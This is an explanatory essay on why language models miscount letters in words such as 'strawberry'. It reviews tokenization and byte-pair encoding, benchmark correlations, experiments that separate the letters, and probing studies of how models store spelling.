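# Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI models because of how the input is represented

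## What does a language model receive in place of letters?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. They do many things that people find hard, yet for years they failed at a few that people find trivial. The best-known example is the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" The answer is three, and in the summer of 2024 ChatGPT usually answered two. At least part of the explanation lies in the form in which the question reaches the model. A person has ten letters in view and can run a finger along them. The model receives a short list of numbers, and the word "strawberry" may be a single one of them. (Pictures arrive in a comparable way, as small squares known as image patches.)

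Brendan Long's essay *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (2025) gives the list for GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The sign ␣ marks a space.

| Text | How | ␣many | ␣R | 's | ␣are | ␣in | ␣strawberry | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5299 | 1991 | 460 | 885 | 553 | 306 | 101830 | 30 |

Each of these eight pieces is a token. The program that cuts the text is the tokenizer, and its full list of possible pieces is the vocabulary. Developers fix both before they train the model. The number 101830 doesn't show that the word has ten letters or that three of them are r's. The R in the question has its own number, 460, which represents only a capital R with a space in front.

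Each token's number is just a label. The model first swaps it for a row in a large table, called the token's embedding, and the rest of the network works on that row. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of a lecture by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, explains that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens and so 50,257 rows. Each row holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are set during training. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar rows, so "cat" lands near "dog" and far from "democracy". The row for "strawberry" should therefore reflect jam, cream and other fruit. It will reflect spelling only to the extent that spelling helped the model predict text during training.

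### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, a procedure that began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation software, which at the time typically worked from a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no good way to handle anything outside the list, such as an unfamiliar German compound. The adapted method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring units inside words, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and counts again. The developer chooses only how many times to repeat this, and the final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one new entry per merge.

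*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a page in an online course by the AI company Hugging Face, uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The course works through the first three merges, and the fourth can be calculated the same way.

| Merge | Most frequent pairs | New token | The five words afterwards |
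|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16, h+u 15 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12, p+ug 5 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p+un 12, p+ug 5, hug+s 5 | pun | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

The pair p+u is initially the second most frequent, with 17 occurrences, but it never becomes a token. The first merge combines the u and g of "pug" into "ug", which reduces the count for p+u to 12, and the second merge removes the remaining 12. The procedure chooses merges by frequency, without regard to syllables or spelling.

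If the eleven entries are numbered from 0 in order of creation, u is 6, "hug" is 9 and "pun" is 10. The model then receives "hugs" as 9, 5 and "pun" as 10. Both words contain one u, but 6 appears in neither sequence. The strawberry problem arises in the same way. The method caught on because it can also encode words that never occurred in the corpus, such as "bug", which the tokenizer writes as b·ug.

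GPT-2's tokenizer starts with the 256 possible values of a byte (the unit in which computers store text), so it can encode any input. Its vocabulary also includes 50,000 tokens formed by merging existing ones and a special end-of-text marker, for a total of 50,257 tokens.

### Why sources disagree about "strawberry"

Popular explanations often show "strawberry" split into tokens, but the splits differ, mostly because they depend on the tokenizer and on whether a space comes before the word. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the word is one token when it follows a space, as in the question above. Without the space, as at the very start of a text, the same tokenizer produces st·raw·berry, the split that Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) print in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* The older GPT-4 uses a different vocabulary and splits the word without a space as str·aw·berry,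 according to the online guide *Tokenization*. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) mistakenly give str·raw·berry for GPT-4o. That spells "strrawberry", and the r's they assign to the three pieces add up to four.

In the most ordinary case, GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as a single token, not as the often-cited pieces "st", "raw" and "berry".

Small edits can change where a text is split into tokens or which number a token gets. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that "February" with a leading space and "February" without one have separate numbers and separate embeddings. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 keeps "running" in one piece but splits "RUNNING" into RUN·NING. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), misspelling "doctor" as "doctro" makes GPT-2's tokenizer produce two tokens, doct·ro, instead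 of one. A person barely notices such differences, but the model receives a different input each time and has to learn from examples that the versions belong together.

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows the same text to be written in many ways. GPT-4o's vocabulary could also spell "strawberry" with ten one-letter tokens, but the tokenizer normally uses one standard segmentation for any given text instead.

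Outsiders cannot look up how some of the newest models split text into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, through a service that returns only token counts, which Anthropic describes as estimates. The service counts two tokens for "pears" after a space, for example, but does not show where the split falls. Companies also change tokenizers between versions, so a split published for one model may be wrong for its successor. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that the same text could now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, measured 1.46 times on one long document.

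### What tokens save and what they hide

Developers accept all this because the alternatives have greater drawbacks. A vocabulary of whole words would never be complete, since new names and terms keep appearing. Single letters would make the vocabulary tiny but the texts very long, which would require more computation because a model runs its entire network once for every token it writes. In an example from Conde and colleagues, the answer "The capital of Spain is Madrid" needs six predictions with GPT-4o's tokens and 25 with letters, not counting spaces. Sennrich and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that longer sequences also put related words further apart, so the network has to carry information over a greater distance. Current vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens are a compromise between whole words and single letters. Companies also charge by the token, so users pay for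 the extra length.

A common rule of thumb is four characters per token. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared many tokenizers and kinds of text and found such rules overly simple. The ratio depends on how closely a text resembles the material used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of letter-level skills, reports an average of 3.17 characters per token on English strings and 1.89 on random ones. People would expect a model to handle common words best, but these are the most likely to reach it as a single token, without their separate letters.

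How much is lost? Long first wrote that GPT-4o could answer the strawberry question only by memorising that token 101830 has three r's. Readers objected, and Long conceded that this was too strong. A model can learn spellings from many sources: dictionaries, typing errors, passages in capitals, computer code that takes words apart. It can then write the word out from memory, much as a person can spell a word heard over the telephone. Long's narrower claim survives the objections. Whatever the model does, it has to rely on something it learned about the token, because it has no letters in the input to count. (Numbers raise the same difficulty, since tokenizers cut them into chunks of digits.)

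### Answering at once and writing first

Whether the model uses its knowledge of spelling depends a good deal on how it answers. To produce each token, a model sends the text so far through a fixed stack of layers once and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the reply begins with the number, a single pass has to recover the letters of token 101830, pick out the r's and add them up. If the model first writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, each letter becomes a separate token in the input to all later passes. When the model reaches the number, it only has to count the r's.

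Such intermediate text is called a reasoning trace. In 2024, models usually wrote one only when a user asked. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (Johnson and Hyland-Wood, 2024) describes models that first answered two, then answered three when told to list the letters before counting. A reader of Long's essay got the right total even from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, by asking for one letter per line with a running tally, although the transcript places the first R beside the letter A. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, wrote a trace without being asked, and took about 22 seconds to answer correctly when Johnson and Hyland-Wood timed it. Letter-counting results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model wrote a trace before answering.

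### Representation failure

A representation failure is an error that occurs because the input format hides information needed for the task, and that shrinks when the model gets the same content in another format. The second condition matters most because it can be tested without examining the model's internals. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tests it by having models count letters in strings with and without commas or spaces between the letters. The study assumes that tokenizers tend to combine runs of two to four letters and that these separators keep the letters apart. The letters and the correct answer stay the same while the grouping changes, so a difference in accuracy points to the format. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of grouping, since separators also lengthen the text and may encourage a model to go letter by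 letter.

Missing knowledge is a different problem, and reformatting the input does not fix it. If a model never learned the name of a village's mayor, putting spaces between the letters of the village's name will not help. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log gave a partly similar explanation for letter-counting errors in a comment on *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). The reader suggested that models had few examples to learn from because people rarely ask in writing how many times a letter appears in a word, since anyone who has typed the word can already count its letters.

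Faulty reasoning is a separate cause of miscounting. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes a model that spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and then said it had two R's. Hidden letters cannot fully explain this error, since the model had just written all ten. The exchange that made the question famous shows the same flaw. In the version that *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) reproduces, ChatGPT found one R in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still maintained that "strawberry" had two.

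Real cases can be mixed. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes "riedenheit", a fragment of *Zufriedenheit*, the German word for contentment, as a single token. When asked to spell the fragment, ChatGPT spelled the full word. When a space precedes the fragment, the tokenizer splits it into three more common pieces, and ChatGPT spelled it correctly. This suggests a representation failure, but Long also found a wording of the request that worked with the single token. The model had some knowledge of the spelling, but whether it could use that knowledge depended on the wording.

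### From rhyme to strawberries

The diagnosis predates the strawberry question. One commenter under Long's essay dates their worries about byte-pair encoding to 2019, when GPT-2 did poorly at poetry and arithmetic. The pattern became clearer in 2020 with GPT-3, which was far better than GPT-2 at parody and satire but only a little better at rhymes, puns and anagrams. Putting spaces between letters noticeably improved its results on anagrams but did little for rhyme, even when users supplied phonetic spellings. By the definition above, the case for blaming the input representation was therefore good for anagrams but weaker for rhyme, which also depends on pronunciation that English spelling only partly records.

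In June 2023, Willison relayed a finding that GPT-4, when told to repeat the string " davidjl", produced "jndl" or "JDL". The string, apparently part of a prolific Reddit user's name, was a single token. In a February 2024 lecture, Karpathy traced several such weaknesses, including trouble with reversing strings and with arithmetic, to tokenization.

The strawberry exchange spread that August and became the standard example of the diagnosis. GPT-4o was still making the error on 26 September, when Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024) reported that it had answered two again that morning. OpenAI's internal code name for o1 was Strawberry. Johnson and Hyland-Wood took the name for a deliberate joke, but the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom Willison quotes, called it a coincidence.

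Researchers soon followed the anecdote with experiments. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which credits the question to Karpathy, asked models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 random words, whether the word contains a given string, how long it is and how many different letters it has. Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 words and came to doubt that tokenization was the fundamental problem.

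## Is tokenization the reason models miscount letters?

The usual answer is yes, because the model receives tokens instead of individual letters. *LLM The Genius Paradox* described this in 2024 as the most popular conjecture among researchers. It fits the anecdotes of miscounting, but so does the possibility that a model can identify every letter in a word and is bad at counting them.

Boman (2026) proves in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that tokenization does not make exact counting impossible. Each r in a text lies inside exactly one token, so the number of r's in the text is the sum of the numbers in its tokens. For the split st·raw·berry, the sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Since a vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle learn how many r's each token contains and add the numbers. Boman reports no experiments, so the proof doesn't show what real models have learned. But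 it separates two possible sources of error, not knowing which letters a token contains, which is a consequence of tokenization, and adding the numbers incorrectly.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If models miscount because tokenization hides the letters, accuracy should depend on how the tokenizer splits the word, and should rise when the letters are given separately. If they miscount because they have trouble adding up the letters, accuracy should depend on how many there are to add up, however the word is split.

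### Which words do models get wrong?

Fu and colleagues drew their 10,000 words at random from a list of a third of a million. They asked eight models for the count of every letter in each word, with no text besides the answer, and marked a word wrong if any one of its counts was wrong. GPT-4o did best and still failed on 17% of the words. Four smaller models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, failed on 63% to 74%. (The prompt contained one worked example, which was "strawberry" with its three r's.)

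They then computed the rank correlation between the errors and several properties of the words. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two orderings agree.

| Property of the word | Rank correlation with errors, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
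| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |

The first row measures repetition. "Unbelievable" has twelve letters but only eight different ones, so it scores four. Repetition was the best predictor of errors in every model, while the number of tokens was a weak one. Word frequency hardly mattered, which doesn't fit the hidden-letter explanation well. If that explanation were right, models should count letters better in common words, because those words appear far more often in training text and give models more chances to learn their spelling.

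The mistakes also suggest that counting is the problem. Models seldom reported letters that were not in the word. Error rates rose sharply for letters that occurred twice or more, and most of those wrong answers were too low. For letters that occur exactly twice, Fu and colleagues also found similar error rates whether the pair was inside one token, like the r's in "berry", or split across two. They concluded that the models could recognise letters but had trouble counting them.

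This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. When a pair is split across two tokens, each letter may still be inside a longer token, where it isn't individually visible to the model. A model that knows roughly which letters a word contains, and answers "one" for each by default, would produce much the same pattern. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility, since most letters occur in a word once or not at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found something close to it in small Gemma and Qwen models, which overwhelmingly answered "1" even though their earlier layers often contained the correct count.

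### Longer words have more tokens

The number of tokens in a word is also a poor measure of how well tokenization hides its letters. Longer words have more letters to count and more tokens, so errors will rise with the number of tokens even if tokenization does no harm. But among words of the same length, more tokens means shorter tokens, which hide the letters less. These effects shift the correlation in opposite directions, so a weak correlation could mean that neither matters or that they partly cancel.

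A partial correlation is the standard way to separate them. If x stands for errors, y for the number of tokens and z for the number of letters, the correlation between errors and tokens that remains after allowing for length is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Tuck and Verma made this calculation for a different task in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models 58 New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players form words from seven given letters. Word length and token count had a correlation of 0.466 across the 2,007 solution words. For five Qwen3 models that share a tokenizer, the partial correlation with success was −0.399 for word length and −0.004 for token count.

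Among words of five and six letters, tokenization still had some effect, but the opposite of the one expected if hidden letters were the problem. Words that form a single token hide their letters most completely, so they should have been harder. But for five-letter words, the average success rate across all the models was 27.1% for single-token words and 21.9% for two-token words. Single-token words are also more common, which may make them easier to produce in a word game, so the result does not carry over directly to counting.

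Fu and colleagues do not give the correlation between length and token count in their own word list. If it were also about 0.466, the formula would reduce GPT-4o's correlation between errors and tokens from 0.19 to about −0.02, and the figures for all eight models would lie between −0.07 and 0.04. This calculation is rough because the word lists and tokenizers differ, but it suggests that word length may fully explain the weak link between tokens and errors. Even so, these figures would not support the hidden-letter explanation, which predicts a clearly negative correlation because, at the same word length, more tokens means shorter tokens, which should lead to fewer errors.

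### Counting a letter and finding it

The results differ when the question asks for a letter's position. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, built questions from 175,000 strings, with equal numbers of each length from 4 to 10 letters. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, four kinds of question and told them to reply with only a number. The table shows correlations averaged over the seven models. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

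| Question | Average accuracy | GPT-4o | Correlation with word length | With number of tokens | With length of the token that holds the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter occur? | 77% | 89% | −0.21 | −0.05 | – |
| How many different letters are there? | 48% | 66% | −0.38 | −0.14 | – |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 44% | 65% | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Where does this letter last occur? | 32% | 63% | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

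The strawberry question was the easiest of the four. Its best predictor was the number of times the letter actually occurs, with an average correlation of −0.31, which agrees with Fu and colleagues. For questions about position, GPT-4o's accuracy correlated most closely with the length of the token containing the letter.

Long tokens tend to occur in long words, so the length problem arises here too. Uzan and Pinter give no partial correlations, but their figures allow a limited check. If token length went with errors only because long words contain long tokens, the partial correlation would be zero, and by the formula above the correlation for token length could not be stronger than the one for word length. For GPT-4o it is stronger, at −0.245 against −0.136 for the first occurrence and −0.259 against −0.180 for the last. Word length alone therefore cannot explain the result, at least if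 the relationships are roughly linear.

The same check gives a positive result for five of the seven models on first occurrences but only two on last occurrences. For letter counting, the result is negative for all seven, because the average length of a word's tokens always correlates more weakly with accuracy than the length of the word does. Word length alone could therefore explain any link between tokenization and counting errors in these data.

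Tokens would matter more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters because counting ignores order. To count the r's in st·raw·berry, a model needs only the number of r's in each token. For most tokens that number is zero or one, so even a guess does fairly well. To find the last r, it needs the lengths of the two tokens before "berry" (2 and 3) and the position of the last r within "berry" (3, counting from zero as the test does), which add up to 8. A model can know that "berry" contains two r's without knowing their positions. Getting one length wrong makes the answer wrong, and a longer token has more positions where the letter could be.

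The overlap of errors fits this account. On questions about last occurrences, most of the models, but not GPT-4o, tended to fail on the same questions. On letter counts, the models shared hardly any errors, which suggests that counting errors depend more on the individual model than on the word.

### English words and random strings

*SyntaxBench* (October 2026) concludes that tokenization "strongly shapes accuracy", whereas Fu and colleagues doubted its role. The benchmark tested eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on letter-level tasks using English words and random strings of the same lengths. In its counting task, models count all the characters in a string, not the occurrences of one letter.

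The argument for tokenization has two parts. First, random strings have fewer characters per token than English words (1.89 against 3.17), so models can identify their letters more easily. Second, accuracy depends on the number of tokens. With thinking mode off and no worked examples in the prompt, models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that form one token, but for only 46.2% of those with six or more. Models were also more accurate on random strings than on English words at every token count found in both groups.

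Accuracy fell from 97.7% (43 of 44) on one-token words to 46.2% on six-token words, but this is weak evidence that models miscount because tokens hide the letters. At the average number of letters per token, a six-token word would have about 19 letters, and counting 19 letters is harder than counting 6. If hidden letters were the only cause, models should also do worst on one-token words, whose letters are the most hidden. They did better on these words, perhaps because they have memorised the lengths of common words.

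Comparing English and random strings at the same token count doesn't control for length. Four tokens cover about 13 letters of English but only about 8 letters of a random string, so models would count letters more accurately in the random strings even if tokenization had no effect.

The benchmark also reports individual mistakes. Gemma4-31B gave 11 as the length of "undeclared", which has ten letters and is split into the tokens unde·cl·ared. Nearly all errors of this kind involved multi-letter tokens, but this does little to identify the cause, because nearly all English words consist of such tokens, including the ones that models count correctly.

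The overall scores are better evidence, because the two sets of strings have matching lengths. These are the results on string length with four worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Thinking mode | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | off | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 91.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 96.5% | 99.5% |
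| Gemma4-31B | off | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | on | 92.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | on | 94.5% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | on | 96.5% | 98.0% |

Seven of the eight models did better on random strings than on English words, and the smallest did worse. Some gaps are small (3.5 points is seven strings out of 200), but Qwen3.5-9B made 42 errors on English words and 6 on random strings. The length problem does not invalidate this comparison, which is the benchmark's best evidence that how words are split into tokens matters.

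It still doesn't prove that visible letters are the reason. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in bracketed lists. The lists had 3 to 15 items with spaces between them, so the models didn't need to know any spelling, but accuracy on lists of common words ranged from 30% to 86%. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B got all the ten-item lists right but only 5% of the eleven-item lists, because it tended to replace odd numbers with even ones.

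When Ait Hou and colleagues filled the lists with random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item, all seven models scored 7 to 24 points higher. Letters play no part in this task, so random strings must have some other advantage. They may be easier to tell apart. The same advantage could explain part of the gap in SyntaxBench. The experiment also shows that models can miscount badly even when every item is visible in the input.

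### Thinking mode and very long texts

SyntaxBench ran some models in thinking mode, where they are supposed to write a reasoning trace before answering. Accuracy on the English words with the most tokens was 75% in this mode and 46.2% without it, but the two figures come from different groups of models, so the difference may not be due to the traces. Qwen3.6-27B ran both ways, and its score on the length of English words rose from 96.5% to 100% with thinking. Gemma4-31B scored 94.5% both ways, but the benchmark's cost table lists an average of zero thinking tokens for it. Either the researchers' software did not record the traces or the model did not write any.

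Thinking did not help on every task. When Qwen3.6-27B had to decide whether a string reads the same in both directions, thinking lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% if the prompt included four worked examples, mainly because the model rejected more real palindromes. Without examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%.

Models scored lowest on a task that required them to extract everything between two given character positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. With four worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B scored 6.75% (7.4% without examples) and no other model scored above 0.5%. The task seems designed to expose tokenization, since finding a position means adding up the lengths of all the tokens before it. But the English texts averaged 2,128 characters, so a person would also have to count slowly and keep track on paper.

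With thinking off, the models could also write at most 2,048 tokens, too few to list the characters of an average text one by one. GPT-OSS-20B scored 5.5% on random texts and 8.0% on English, but this comparison is unclear because the random texts were much longer, at 3,593 characters on average. The 6.75% ceiling therefore reflects the difficulty of keeping a very long count at least as much as tokenization hiding the letters.

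### How many errors disappear when the letters are separate?

Correlations provide only limited evidence that tokenization causes miscounting. A more direct test, which follows from the definition of a representation failure, is to give the model the letters separately and measure what share of its errors disappears. That share can be attributed to tokenization.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, came closest to testing tokenization alone by leaving the text unchanged and replacing the standard segmentation with single-character tokens from the same vocabulary. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* used random strings of a's and b's and separated the letters with quotation marks and commas. The table gives its results for counting a's, with and without written steps before the answer.

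| Test | Standard format | Separate letters | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, letters in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10–20 letters, no steps | 30.1% | 50.7% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10–20 letters, written steps | 45.7% | 96.8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30–40 letters, no steps | 6.4% | 7.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30–40 letters, written steps | 2.0% | 56.1% | 55% |

The result for Llama could overstate or understate the effect of tokenization. Zheng and colleagues chose words of 5 to 10 letters that each form a single token, which is where tokenization should do the most harm. But Llama had never been trained on text split into single characters, and a model that had might gain much more. When given input in this form, Llama kept only 79% of its usual performance over 20 general benchmarks, and its score on CUTE, an existing test of letter-level skills, fell by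 15.3 points.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* also made open models use single-character tokens and found no consistent improvement in letter counting. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters did not reliably help either. The paper concludes that this refutes the tokenization conjecture. That conclusion is too strong given the gains in the table, but the result is consistent with the rows without written steps, where most errors remained.

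The rows with written steps explain much of the disagreement. When the model answers at once, it almost always fails to count 30 to 40 letters correctly, whether or not the letters are separated. Written steps make the adding much easier because the model can keep a running count. The main remaining obstacle is then identifying the letters in each token, unless the steps also spell the word out correctly.

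Tokenization's share of the errors can't be given as a single number, because the effect of separating the letters depends on whether the model also writes out its steps. On strings of 10 to 20 letters, separating the letters raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 21 points and written steps raised it by about 16, but the two together raised it by about 67. Boman makes the general point that a change that reduces errors doesn't identify their only cause, because the parts of the system interact.

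When models answer without written steps, letters hidden by tokenization seem to account for about a fifth to a third of counting errors on short words and strings, and for very few on long strings. When models write a running count, hidden letters can account for nearly all errors. These estimates come from two fairly small models from 2024 and apply only to counting. None of the experiments asked for a letter's position, where the correlations give more reason to expect a large effect.

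## What happens inside a model when it spells or counts letters?

Models that miscount the letters in a word can usually spell it. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of roughly 7 billion parameters three worked examples, such as "hello" followed by h e l l o, then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of 19,724 tokens correctly. The weakest model, Amber-6.7B, spelled 58.9% of a smaller set correctly. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and the fifth more than 70% of the time.

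The test left out words that span several tokens because they would have made it too easy. In "token·s", for example, the last letter is a token of its own. With single-token words, the models had to rely on what they had learned during training.

### Where the spelling could come from

Training text sometimes gives a word's spelling directly, as when someone writes "t h e" with spaces. It also gives indirect evidence, because small edits change how a tokenizer splits a word. For example, the text contains both "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro", split as doct·ro, with similar words around them. Predicting text well in both places is easier if the model's numbers for these tokens reflect the letters they share. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested this on simple word vectors and found that the amount of variation in tokenization affected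 how much the vectors reflected letters.

A word's part of speech also gives clues about its letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, because so many end in "-ly". A model that has learned which tokens are adverbs can guess that they contain a y without having seen any of them spelled out. Kaushal and Mahowald found that such clues explain only part of what models learn about letters. They found less support for the simpler ideas that models learn mainly from alphabetical lists or memorise the common words that people sometimes spell out. Models knew first letters only slightly better than second letters, whereas learning from alphabetical lists should have produced a much larger difference. Models also didn't do best on frequent tokens, as they should have if they had memorised common words.

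### Reading letters from an embedding

The usual tool for such questions is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. They run many words through the model, save the numbers at one place in the network, and train the probe to predict a fact about each word, such as its last letter. Then they test it on words that it hasn't seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the saved list of numbers **h** by a table of weights *W*,

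$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h},$$

which gives one score per possible answer, and picks the highest. If the probe does well on new words, the activations contain information about the fact.

An early example is the SpellingBee probe from *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021). The probe had to spell out a whole token from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 tokens, it spelled 31.8% of unseen tokens from RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% from GPT2-Medium, both small models by today's standards. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it spelled none. Some of this success came from related words, since training on "dog" makes "dogs" easier to spell. When Itzhak and Levy removed close relatives from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%.

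Later probes had a simpler task, which was to predict whether a token contains a given letter. A probe can score well on this by picking out long tokens, because a ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, and the accuracy for GPT-J, a 2021 model, fell from 88.0% to 84.0%. Kaushal and Mahowald had reported a score of 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J, but according to Sato and Sasano that figure covers only the letter z.

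Sato and Sasano also tested where the knowledge comes from by training small models from scratch on altered text. The table shows how often a probe correctly predicted whether a token contained a given letter, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training text | Model with byte-pair tokens | Model with whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
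| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The random strings in the second row keep the grammar and sense of each sentence but break the link between form and meaning, so "dream", "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look alike. Most of the letter knowledge then disappears.

The 58.2% in the last row is more surprising, because random letters contain no language to learn from. The only remaining source of information is the tokenizer. In the small vocabulary built from "hug", "pug" and "pun", the tokenizer always merges u and g, so within a word the token u never comes right before the token g. A model can learn something about the letters at the edges of its tokens from gaps like this one. To check, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with their own merge rules and again trained on random letters. The probe reached 62.4%, but fell to 50.1% when they swapped the tokens at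 random, which erased the traces of the rules.

### Later letters appear in deeper layers

An embedding seems to hold only part of a spelling. Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe for each letter position. The probes recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of the three models with large vocabularies, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The same models could still write those letters, so the information had to come from further up in the network.

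They then probed every layer while the model was spelling. For example, after the model had spelled the first two letters of "token", they took the activations from which it was about to predict k. The probes' accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B. It was almost perfect near the final layer.

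The near-perfect scores at the end are expected, because the model is about to write the letter and its last layers have to contain it. How late the letter appears is more informative. These probes also had an advantage over the embedding probes, since the activations reflect the letters already written. After t, o, k, e, the letter n is a good guess. Some of what looks like stored spelling may therefore be ordinary prediction of the next letter.

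*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The researchers probed 16 models and measured how far each probe beat a guess based only on general properties of the word, such as its length. For the last letter, 73% of that advantage was already present in the embedding, compared with only 53% to 56% for the first letter. The difference may come from the study's design. Words could span several tokens, and the same final token could occur in both the training and the test words. A probe trained on many words ending in the token "ing" can learn to link that token with g without using any information about spelling. Acharya and colleagues note this weakness.

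### From letters to a count

Datta and colleagues traced the count through the network. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", split equally among words where the answer was 1, 2 or 3. Each model had to produce the number in a single pass. Accuracy was close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers, while the Gemma and Qwen models almost always answered "1", which is correct for a third of the prompts. Most of the versions trained to follow instructions alternated between 1 and 2 and reached about 40%.

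Linear probes found the right count far more often than the models did. Probes trained on the activations at the word's last token were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words where the model answered wrongly. At the last token of the whole prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Datta and colleagues concluded that the count exists inside the model but is partly lost before the model answers.

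Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happens in the last layers. A model normally computes scores for the next token only after the final layer, when it multiplies its activations by an output table with one row per token. The logit lens applies the same table to the activations of earlier layers, as if the model had to answer there. For about 100 prompts with wrong answers, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the default answer "1" by about 30 points, and the corresponding rise in Llama-3.2-3B was about 7 points.

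They describe this as suppression of the correct answer, but their measurement doesn't show that. They chose prompts where the model ended up wrong, so a gap between the wrong and correct answers had to appear at some point. The gap would also grow if the wrong answer gained probability while the correct one stayed low. A late gap therefore shows that the default answer pulls ahead late, but not that the correct answer was ever ahead.

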